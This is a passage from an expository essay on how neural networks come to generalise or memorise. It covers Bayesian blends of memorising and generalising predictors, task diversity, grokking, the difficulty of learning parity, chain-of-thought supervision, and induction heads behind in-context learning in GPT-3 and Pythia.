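- **Linear regression.** Each task is a hidden list of coefficients. The network sees inputs with slightly noisy outputs and predicts the output for a new input.
- **Classification.** The network sees a series of noisy items, each with one of two labels, and has to give the label of a last item that also appeared earlier in the series.

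Each setting has two natural ways to predict. The *memorising predictor* stores the training tasks and averages their predictions, giving more weight to tasks that better fit the sequence so far. The *generalising predictor* does the same for every task that could have come from the same source, including ones that never appeared in training. With urns, this means counting the balls of each type and adding one to each count. With regression, it means ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits the coefficients while keeping them fairly small.

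Suppose training used only two urns of red and blue balls, one 50 percent red and the other 90 percent red. A new urn then yields 30 red balls in 100 draws. The memorising predictor assigns almost all probability to the 50 percent urn, so it predicts red with probability 0.5. The generalising predictor predicts red with probability 31/102, or about 0.3. On the two training urns, though, the memorising predictor does slightly better because it has stored their exact proportions.

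Wurgaft and colleagues found that their transformers mostly behaved like one of these predictors or a blend of the two. The formula for the blend is

η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where

- η is the natural logarithm of the odds of the memorising predictor against the generalising one;
- N is the number of training steps;
- ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's;
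- K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, in bits;
- α describes how quickly the returns from further training diminish;
- β describes how strongly complexity counts against a predictor;
- γ is a constant that sets how much evidence a given amount of training provides.

The factor ln 2 converts bits into the units of the natural logarithm. The memorising predictor's share of the blend is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η)), and the generalising predictor makes up the rest. The shares are equal when η is 0, and the memorising predictor's share rises to 88 percent when η is 2.

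The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before seeing the data by how much better one hypothesis explains the data than the other. The more complex predictor starts out less likely, and if β is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves its prior probability. Each training example adds some evidence for the predictor with the lower loss. An ideal learner would use every example fully, but a network's loss typically falls towards its floor in proportion to 1/N^α, so it learns less from later examples. Adding up these shrinking contributions gives total evidence proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as much training gives twice as much evidence.

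In a simplified version with invented numbers, a general rule takes 200 bits, plus 0.1 bit per example because its predictions are slightly worse. A table of stored tasks takes 10 bits per task and has no extra loss. Every example counts fully, and the network uses whichever takes fewer bits in total.

| Number of tasks | Table | Rule after 1,000 examples | Rule after 8,000 examples | Rule after 100,000 examples |
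| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 bits | 300 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,200 bits |
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 300 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,200 bits |
| 1,000 | 10,000 bits | 300 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,200 bits |

With 10 tasks, the table always has the lower penalty. With 100 tasks, the rule has the lower penalty until 8,000 examples, after which its small losses add up to more than the table's penalty. With 1,000 tasks, the switch comes at 98,000 examples. Diminishing returns greatly increase the number of examples needed for the switch. If the evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, the switch at 100 tasks would come at 64 million examples rather than 8,000.

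Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the complexities by writing each predictor as a short computer program, adding any data it had to store, and compressing the result. They then fitted α, β and γ to most of their combinations of task number and training time, and tested the formula on the rest. Its predicted blends closely matched the transformers' outputs. The formula explained 97 percent of the variation on average in linear regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn setting, and the average agreement was 0.92 in classification. Some of this is unsurprising, because a blend of two good predictors will usually be close to a network that behaves like one or the other. It is more impressive that the formula also predicted which predictor a network would resemble, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99, without using any information about the weights.

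The networks were small, however, and the number of tasks ranged only from 4 to 4,096. The formula also does not apply to the first part of training, before a network resembles either predictor. Extending these results to a language model would be a large step, because a language model has far more than two possible strategies.

### More tasks and more training

The invented table contains both effects that Wurgaft and colleagues set out to explain. Down each column, increasing the number of tasks favours the rule. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had found this in transformers trained on regression problems with eight coefficients. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks did well on those tasks and poorly on new ones, just like the memorising predictor. As the number of tasks grew,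 they moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences from the same tasks made the network more like the memorising predictor. Above that threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

The threshold is low relative to the number of possible regression problems. It only roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Training on more data did not make up for having too few tasks. Raventós and colleagues want to know how this carries over to language, but it is not clear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them.

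Along a row of the table, more training favours memorising. In 2023, Singh and colleagues described what they called the transient nature of in-context learning: a network learned to classify an item by copying its label from earlier in the sequence, then lost this ability after enough training. Varma and colleagues report that the loss occurred without weight decay but not with it, which fits their theory that weight decay favours general circuits. In 2025, Singh and colleagues attributed the rise and fall to strategies that both compete and cooperate inside the network. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that no particular circuit can fully explain the loss, because they saw the same shift to memorising in the urn setting, where the copying circuit never forms.

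The formula also predicts that the time the relapse takes grows faster than the number of tasks. This is partly because evidence accumulates slowly, and partly because a table of many tasks makes nearly the same predictions as the rule, so memorising reduces the loss only slightly. If that reduction became small enough, the relapse might never happen. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues saw the time grow this way, although with 256 and 512 tasks the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted.

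The two groups disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained a small model for four times as long and found that the threshold stayed where it was. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift back towards memorising even with many tasks. If they are right, the threshold may only mark where the drift becomes too slow to notice in an ordinary training run. This may not matter much in practice, because developers eventually stop training, but it matters for claims that enough variety makes a general rule permanent.

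The general rule comes last in grokking but not in the relapse, because the loss differs. In modular addition, the rule gets every training example right, so a table is no more accurate, and weight decay can gradually shift the network towards the rule. In the urn setting, the table is slightly more accurate on the training tasks, and this advantage adds up. But the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues cannot explain the delay in grokking. It has no term for how hard a solution is to find, so it would favour the rule from the start.

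Larger networks also seem more likely to memorise. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rose when they made a small model deeper or wider, though widening their larger model made no difference. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, networks with wider feed-forward modules memorised more and had a lower β, which sets the penalty for complexity. So scaling up a network may not make it more general if its data stay the same.

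### Why simple functions might have an advantage

Wurgaft and colleagues assume a bias towards simplicity and do not explain where it comes from. One explanation involves the *parameter-function map*, which matches each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued that simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones, so a network is likely to end up with a simple function even if nothing else favours simplicity.

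A tiny example makes this plausible. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and three weights, one for each input and one constant. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. If each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Sixteen of them give the same output whatever the inputs are. The other eleven each compute a different function, such as "both inputs are 1". Picking the weights at random would therefore give a constant function more than half the time. Gradient descent does not pick at random, so this argument works only if training finds functions roughly in proportion to how many settings produce them.

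Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, looks more closely at the settings around a solution. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and the best value is 0. If the loss is w², it stays below 0.0001 for values between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴, it stays below 0.0001 for values between −0.1 and 0.1, a range ten times as wide. The second solution needs less precision. The theory measures this with a number called the learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the cost of a solution is approximately

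n × average loss + learning coefficient × ln n

and the learner favours the solution with the lowest cost. With few examples, a solution that needs little precision can have the advantage even if its loss is a bit higher. With enough examples, the loss decides, since n grows much faster than ln n. This is the same pattern as the relapse into memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) that uses the theory to explain it. Here too there is a gap between the theory and practice, because a network under gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner.

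### Deep learning as a search for programs

A more ambitious hypothesis is that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, which means finding a program that produces given data. This view seems fairly common among researchers who study the insides of networks, and it resembles Sutskever's picture of gradient descent as a search over small programs. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal version of program synthesis in the 1960s, but no computer can run it, just as none can run Sutskever's ideal compressor. According to the hypothesis, gradient descent works very differently but often arrives at the same kind of result, a compact procedure built from simple parts.

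The trigonometric algorithm is the clearest example, but there are others in image recognition. In InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, Olah and colleagues (2020) found a detector for dog heads that takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Edge detectors help the network recognise wheels, faces and buildings. This reuse across tasks looks more like a program with shared subroutines than a thousand separate tables. The hypothesis would also explain why networks do well on unseen data even when they have more than enough weights to memorise the training set.

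However, this evidence is selective. Researchers can describe only the circuits they find, and the parts of a network they cannot analyse might be large tangles of memorised patterns. The examples also do not establish that training consistently favours short programs. Sutskever called the success of the search a miracle, and supporters of the hypothesis accept that they cannot yet explain it.

### Simple for which network?

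Whether a rule is simple also depends on the network's architecture, much as the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The unit with 27 settings adds its inputs and cannot compute "exactly one input is 1". If it multiplied them instead, and each input were −1 or 1, it could compute this in one step, because the product is −1 only when the inputs differ.

Real networks show the same dependence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts a finding by Zhong and colleagues that networks can learn modular addition with the trigonometric "clock" algorithm or another called "pizza", and can even run several algorithms side by side. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which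 would be 56 for a modulus of 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings also led to different circuits. The paper argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these variants, so the disagreement is partly about the level of detail at which to compare them. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts a transformer's freedom to memorise, which is expected to make the network skip the long memorising phase.

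People can also misjudge what is simple for a network. Multiplication modulo a prime looked messier than addition when researchers searched it for the same circular patterns. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using the wrong mathematical tool, and that the network turns multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, every number except 0 is the remainder of a power of 3. Dividing 3² by 7 leaves 2, and dividing 3³ by 7 leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 then becomes adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, as 12 does. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that, for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96.

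The objection hardly affects the comparison between a fixed rule and a growing table. Whatever the architecture, the table needs more room for each new task and the rule does not, so with enough tasks the rule will be simpler. But the architecture can change how many tasks are enough. If the rule in the invented example took 1,500 bits instead of 200, the table would always be simpler at 100 tasks, and the rule would need more than 150 tasks to have any advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues measured complexity in compressed computer code, left out the software library that both predictors relied on, and used β to allow for the difference between code and a transformer. They regard this simple conversion as a crucial limitation. Singular learning theory does measure complexity within a particular architecture, but for that reason Carroll and colleagues could not calculate it directly for the two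 predictors, and their analysis remained qualitative.

The objection is more serious for the idea that training finds the shortest program in any ordinary sense. Power and colleagues tried the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which a programmer could write in one line. Their network memorised the equations it was trained on but never generalised within the training time they allowed, even with up to 95 percent of the table to learn from. The same kind of network did learn to divide x by y if y is odd and otherwise to subtract y from x, which seems a clumsier rule.

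## Which solutions gradient descent can reach

Power and colleagues' network never found the rule x³ + xy² + y. Researchers understand a similar failure much better in a task called parity, which has a short general rule but almost no small improvements on the way to that rule. This makes parity a hard test for the premise that a series of small improvements leads to general machinery.

### Parity

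In a parity task, each input is a string of random bits, and the label is "odd" if the bits in a particular subset have an odd sum and "even" otherwise. For example, if the string has 16 bits and the subset is bits 2, 5 and 11, the label is "odd" when one or all three of those bits are 1. The network is given only the strings and labels, so it has to learn which bits matter.

Suppose there are just two bits and both count. The sum is odd for 01 and 10, and even for 00 and 11. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the sum is odd half the time, and the same is true for the second bit. A network that uses only one bit therefore does no better than guessing, but one that uses both can get every answer right.

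Partial knowledge is just as useless in longer strings. If the true subset is 2, 5 and 11, someone who guesses 2, 5 and 12 gets the right answer only when bits 11 and 12 are equal, which is half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that every wrong subset is right half the time, so the accuracy of a guess doesn't show which of its bits are correct. There are 560 possible subsets of 3 bits among 16, and about 600 million of 16 bits among 32.

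An ordinary algorithm can find the subset without trying every possibility. If a string has 1s only in positions 2, 7 and 9 and its label is "odd", then an odd number of those three positions belong to the subset. Each example gives an equation like this, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations by combining them to remove one unknown at a time. A few dozen random strings are usually enough to identify the subset in a 32-bit string. So neither a lack of data nor a complicated answer makes parity hard for a network.

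### How little the gradient depends on the answer

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on which subset is the right one. Write the label as +1 or −1. With squared error, the label affects a weight's gradient only through an average over all strings of

label × (change in the network's output per unit change in the weight)

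This average measures the correlation between the label and the second factor, and the second factor is the same function of the string for every subset. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so a single function cannot correlate strongly with many of them. Its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most the average of the function's square. Strings of *d* bits have 2^d parities, which is more than a billion when *d* is 30, so the mean squared correlation is at most the average of the function's square divided by 2^d.

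The updates are therefore almost identical whichever subset is right. The calculation applies to any architecture, including deeper or wider networks. In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network with more than enough units to compute any parity did no better than chance once the strings had about 30 bits. The formal proof that training fails also assumes a small error in each gradient, but this error can be much smaller than a computer's rounding errors.

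### Hidden progress

Gradient descent is more likely to succeed if only a few bits matter. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 were relevant. With suitable settings, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most of these runs, the error hardly changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

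Two results suggest that the networks did not find the right subset by random search. In a million runs of one set-up, no network succeeded almost at once, whereas a random guesser is sometimes lucky on an early try. The time a network needed also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues attribute the success to a faint signal in the gradient. For example, suppose a string has five bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A single unit, whose five weights all start at 1, outputs the weighted sum of the bits if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 strings, the slope of the loss is −0.1875 for the weights of the two relevant bits and +0.0625 for the other three, so the first update raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest.

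This unit cannot compute parity on its own, so its accuracy might not improve at all. But the right subset of bits is already visible in the changes to its weights. No single bit predicts the label here either. The signal arises because the unit's output depends on all the bits together.

The signal fades quickly as the task grows. For a unit like this one, the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1), where *n* is the length of the string and *k* is the number of relevant bits. Doubling the length of the string therefore requires about 4 times as many examples if 3 bits are relevant, and about 500 times as many if 10 are. Barak and colleagues proved that the error of a simplified network doesn't drop below 49 percent until nearly all of the training time has passed.

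Their results make the fifth premise more plausible in one respect, because the small improvements need not show up in performance straight away. Nanda and colleagues found the same with modular addition. But gradient descent needs a detectable signal to follow, and with 16 relevant bits among 32 there is practically none.

### Proofs that a network can learn anything learnable

Two theoretical results seem to contradict this. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent can train a network of reasonable size to learn whatever any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. Stochastic gradient descent bases each update on a small sample of the data. An algorithm is "efficient" if the time and the number of examples it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

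However, the proof needs special conditions. Abbe and Sandon construct the starting weights, rather than choosing them at random, so that the updates carry out the steps of an existing learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Each update also has to use a single example, because averaging over many examples mixes up the information they contain. With full averages and even a tiny amount of noise, they proved that no choice of starting weights lets a network of reasonable size learn parity in a reasonable time. They grant that there may be no practical reason to run an algorithm this way. Their result mainly limits what anyone can prove about the weaknesses of deep learning.

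Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, object that such a network does not discover the algorithm, because its designers have already built the algorithm in. Their own network reuses one small set of weights across the whole input and in every layer. Because the set is so small, a random start has some chance of encoding any given short program. Their procedure tries many random starts and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples.

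This network discovers a learning algorithm through its random initialization, not through gradient descent. The weights that encode the program never change after initialization, and gradient descent only stores the training examples in a separate memory layer. The search is also impractically slow. In the proof, a program of size *s* requires on the order of s² weights, each with about *s* possible values. Even if we ignore the constants, a program of size 10 would turn up about once in 10^100 tries. Goel and colleagues say the constants are far too large for practical use, and they suspect that problems of this kind may need exhaustive search.

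The two proofs show that a network can hold a general learning algorithm, and that stochastic gradient descent can run one or supply it with data. Neither shows that ordinary training reaches general strategies by small improvements.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier to learn if the training data include the steps of the calculation. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) split the relevant bits into pairs and gave the network the parity of each pair, then the parity of each pair of results, and so on up to the final answer.

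With 16 relevant bits among 32, there are 15 steps, and each depends on only two earlier values. At the first step, the network has to find the right pair among the 496 pairs of input bits. By the last step, it can also use the 14 earlier results, so there are 1,035 possible pairs. The 15 steps together have fewer than 16,000 possible pairs, whereas there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 bits from 32. The network also gets separate feedback on each step, so it can learn one pair before it has found the others.

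During training, the network is given the correct results of the earlier steps. Afterwards it has to use its own results, so one mistake can make the final answer wrong. But if each of the 15 steps goes wrong only once in a thousand times, the final answer will be wrong at most 1.5 percent of the time.

Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network can learn parity efficiently in this way. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT, an early Google language model, on parity with 32 bits, half of them relevant. It learned nothing in over two million steps when trained only on the final answers, but learned the task easily when the training also included the intermediate answers.

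*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it sees the correct earlier steps. If it has to build on its own steps instead, it still needs very few updates, provided it has extra data for checking those steps. The network had a lot of help, however. Kim and Suzuki fixed its feed-forward layer in advance to compute the parity of any two bits, so it only had to learn which two positions to look at.

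Labels for only some of the operations can be enough. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the input was a set of small pictures, each with a line sloping up or down, and the answer depended on whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. A network trained only on the final answer learned the task with one or two pictures but failed completely with three. It learned quickly when each picture's slope was also labeled. Training on a different task first can also help. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) covers the easier kind of parity, in which every symbol in the string counts. A one-layer transformer that has learned a simpler task called "even pairs" can solve this parity task without further training by applying its predictions repeatedly.

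Wies and colleagues extend their proof to any function that a computer can compute efficiently. A network can learn such a function if the training data contain a label for every step of the computation. This result is probably more relevant to language models than the other universality results, because people often write out the steps of their reasoning. Wies and colleagues cite a study by Nye and colleagues in which training on intermediate calculations raised a language model's accuracy at adding eight-digit numbers from about 35 percent to over 99 percent.

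But it is weaker evidence for strategies that no one designed. Whoever writes the labels for parity must already know the subset, and the labels spell out a method for using it. The network generalises to new strings, but a person found much of the strategy.

### Attention patterns in language models

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models face something like the parity problem. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head determines how much information every position takes from each earlier one. To learn a skill, a model often has to discover which few earlier tokens matter, much as a network learning parity has to discover which bits count.

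They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies, called checkpoints, from throughout training. They used five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and ten models of each size that differed in their random starting weights. Each model had to complete four prompts:

- **Copying.** The prompt contains a string that runs from 1 to 9, then the same string without its last token. The model should supply the 9.
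- **In-context repetition.** A word made of two tokens, "atten" and "tion", appears earlier in the text. When "atten" comes up again, the model should continue with "tion".
- **Pattern completion.** The model continues a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification.** The prompt mentions Mary and John, and the model has to work out that Mary is the one who receives something.

Baherwani and colleagues counted a skill as present once the right token was the model's most likely output. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten models did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned earlier on average, although the timing varied a lot between models of the same size. The probability of the right token usually stayed low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. (How sudden such jumps really are is a matter of dispute.)

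To find out what had changed, they gave the last checkpoint before the jump the same prompt. Without changing any weights, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the next checkpoint and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They did this for every head, and then replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together, which recovered most of the improvement. In the copying task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both.

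So the earlier model could already do much of the task if it attended to the right positions. The experiment has weaknesses, though. Choosing the 16 heads that help most on a prompt and then testing them on the same prompt is likely to overstate how much they help. Models also learned different prompts for the same task at different times. In the 410-million-parameter models, the helpful heads for different copying prompts overlapped on average nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but in one model only 1.4 times as much. A later model's attention pattern can depend on everything its earlier layers have learned, so a transplanted pattern may also carry over the effects of other changes.

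### What became unlearnable, and at what size

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on two artificial tasks that do. In the first, the *linear map*, the model receives a row of random bits and has to predict a second row. Each bit in the second row is the parity of a fixed subset of the bits in the first, so the model has to solve many parity problems at once.

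With 16 bits per row and subsets of 3, a one-layer transformer learned the task in jumps. At one jump they examined closely, the model learned a single output bit, and two heads that had been spreading their attention evenly concentrated on the bits that determined it. Models with different starting weights learned the output bits in a different order. The size of the subsets and the length of the row together determined whether the model could learn within 10,000 steps:

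| Bits in a row | Bits in each subset | Possible subsets | Result after 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | learned |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | learned |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 | no progress |
| 32 | 16 | about 600 million | not learned |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | learned |

The hard part was finding the relevant bits, not adding them up, so the length of the rule doesn't explain these results. The parity of all 32 bits involves more bits than the parity of 3, but the model doesn't have to find out which bits matter. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged every head towards the correct bits, the model learned parities of 8 bits out of 16 in under 1,000 steps.

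The second task used *cellular automata*, rows of coloured cells that change according to a fixed rule, like a one-dimensional version of Conway's Game of Life. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There were 256 possible rules, so the model also had to infer from the earlier rows which one was in use. Inferring the rule is a more general strategy than computing the parity of a fixed subset, because the model has to adapt to each new sequence.

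Longer rows made the initial plateau longer, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. The task was otherwise the same at every length, and when models were nudged towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of row length. The number of possible rules mostly had no effect on the plateau. The comparison is imperfect because each batch contained a fixed number of tokens, so longer rows meant fewer examples per batch. "Unlearnable" here means not learned within 10,000 steps, and longer training might have solved some of these cases.

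The architecture mattered too, but no design was best for both tasks. More attention heads generally helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. But when the total width was fixed, dividing it into 128 tiny heads worked well for the linear map and slowed learning on the cellular automata. Extra layers helped with the automata, but on the linear map a one-layer model reliably succeeded where models with 8 or 12 layers failed. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions through fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as the transformer and made progress with 32 bits, where the transformer was stuck. It did worse on the automata.

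Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their language models were small and the skills elementary. The correct patterns in the artificial tasks also depended only on position, whereas many patterns in language depend on what the text says. Their results still give a reason not to treat scale as a single quantity, because larger Pythia models learned the four skills earlier, but extra depth made the linear map harder to learn.

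### Where small improvements come from

Parity on random bits is an unusually hard test because the data contain no easy cases. A small change to the data can add some. Suppose again that the answer depends on two bits, but each is 1 only a tenth of the time. Answering "even" every time is now right 82 percent of the time, an answer based on the first bit alone is right 90 percent of the time, and using both bits is always right. The rule is the same, but each step towards it now improves accuracy. As Barak and colleagues note, several groups have proved that networks can learn parity efficiently when the inputs are not uniformly random.

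Ordinary text probably contains many such footholds. Short sums appear alongside long ones, and a model can learn to copy a word from the previous sentence before it has to copy one from several pages back. Developers can also add footholds on purpose. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on artificial data, either nested brackets or cellular automata, before training them on text. The models then learned to repeat text from their context sooner, even counting the extra training, but they did not consistently improve at completing patterns. These results are tentative because the study used only four sets of starting weights.

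The fifth premise is therefore too strong as a claim about gradient descent in general. Whether small improvements lead to a general strategy depends on the data, the architecture and the size of the network, and gradient descent can fail to reach a strategy that is short, accurate and well within the network's capacity. This also limits the argument from simplicity. A rule may be much simpler than a table of answers, but its simplicity has no effect until training has built at least part of it. Barak and colleagues leave open how often real tasks, such as language and programming, contain parts that resemble parity, so it is hard to predict which general strategies a language model will miss.

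## Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is probably the best candidate for a general strategy that gradient descent found while only reducing prediction error. A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, a prompt might contain several words with stray punctuation between the letters, each followed by the clean word, and then one more word for the model to clean up.

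### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this ability on eight OpenAI models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. The largest was GPT-3. Each model attempted the tasks with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as the prompt could hold, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

Brown and colleagues already knew that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, could learn in context to some extent, but the results were poor, with a score of only 4 percent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. However, the loss of language models had fallen smoothly as the models grew, so they thought it plausible that in-context learning would also improve strongly with size. They forecast only this general trend, not which tasks would improve or at what size.

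The results matched the general forecast. GPT-3 scored 30 percent on Natural Questions with examples and 15 percent without them. Across 42 benchmarks, scores without examples rose steadily with model size, and scores with examples rose faster. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format made the smallest model much worse but raised GPT-3's score from 76 to 86 percent.

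Individual tasks were less regular. The model with 13 billion weights got two-digit additions right only half the time, while GPT-3 got them all right. But GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, even with examples. The benefit of examples also varied a lot between tasks, as these GPT-3 scores show:

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
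| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Questions from the web (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters were rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Such examples might teach the model something new, or they might only indicate which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues think this varies by task. The ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a page of examples can't teach French. Arithmetic seems to come mostly from pretraining too, because GPT-3 did much better without examples than any of the smaller models did with them. But GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Of 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, only 17 turned up in a search of the training data, and GPT-3 often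 made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1.

The word puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt. GPT-3 could rarely solve them without examples, and they are artificial enough that they probably never appeared in the training text, although Brown and colleagues could not confirm this. If the puzzles were new, the improvement from examples is transfer, the most demanding of the three senses of "general". Some of the improvement might still come from learning the answer format, which an instruction alone can leave unclear.

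### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail one mechanism behind in-context learning, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", these heads make "B" more likely to come next.

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each position in the text. The *key* describes the position, the *query* determines which keys will match, and the *value* holds the information to pass on. Each position takes most of its information from positions whose keys match its query. Given the sequence "A B ... A", the steps are:

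1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B now holds two facts: its own token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the *induction head* builds its keys from the second kind of fact. At the final A, its query matches positions that come straight after an A, so it attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B forward and raises the score for B as the next token.

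The induction head needs the previous-token head, because B's position would otherwise contain no information about A. This is why the mechanism normally takes at least two layers. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar pair of heads in Pythia's copying task. Neither head can do the job alone, but the previous-token head could have formed first because the last two tokens usually predict the next one better than the last token does. Gradient descent could then have reached the pair in small steps.

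The procedure works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no table of common phrases could predict. So the strategy is general in the sense that it handles unseen inputs. It can also make predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. Once induction heads had formed, models became better at completing the name "Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs".

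### Causes and correlations

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They trained 34 transformers and saved copies of each during training. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. An advantage of 0.4 in cross-entropy loss means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early. Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

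The timing is only a correlation. Models might learn to combine heads from different layers at that point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. The timing is weaker evidence for the large models because there were only about 15 saved copies to compare.

Two experiments provide causal evidence. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. This supplies the information that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and larger models acquired it earlier in training. In the second, they removed individual heads from trained models. In small models that had attention but no feed-forward modules, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their large models. They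 graded the strength of their evidence as follows, where "mechanistic" means that it comes from knowing how the heads work:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward modules | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

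Copying exact phrases would not be enough for most of the tasks GPT-3 attempted. But Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that match by meaning, in a model with 13 billion weights. One attended to the corresponding words when the model translated a sentence between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. These examples suggest that one component can serve several tasks, but there are only a few of them, and Olsson and colleagues did not work out how the heads match by meaning.

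Another reason for caution about the larger claim is that this measure seems to miss much of what made GPT-3 impressive. The advantage at the 500th token over the 50th ended up at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes, whereas Brown and colleagues found that few-shot performance rose steeply with size. Olsson and colleagues also point out that a model gets better at predicting the 50th token as training goes on. This probably makes the same advantage harder to achieve, so other mechanisms may contribute to it later in training.

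### One attention layer as one gradient step

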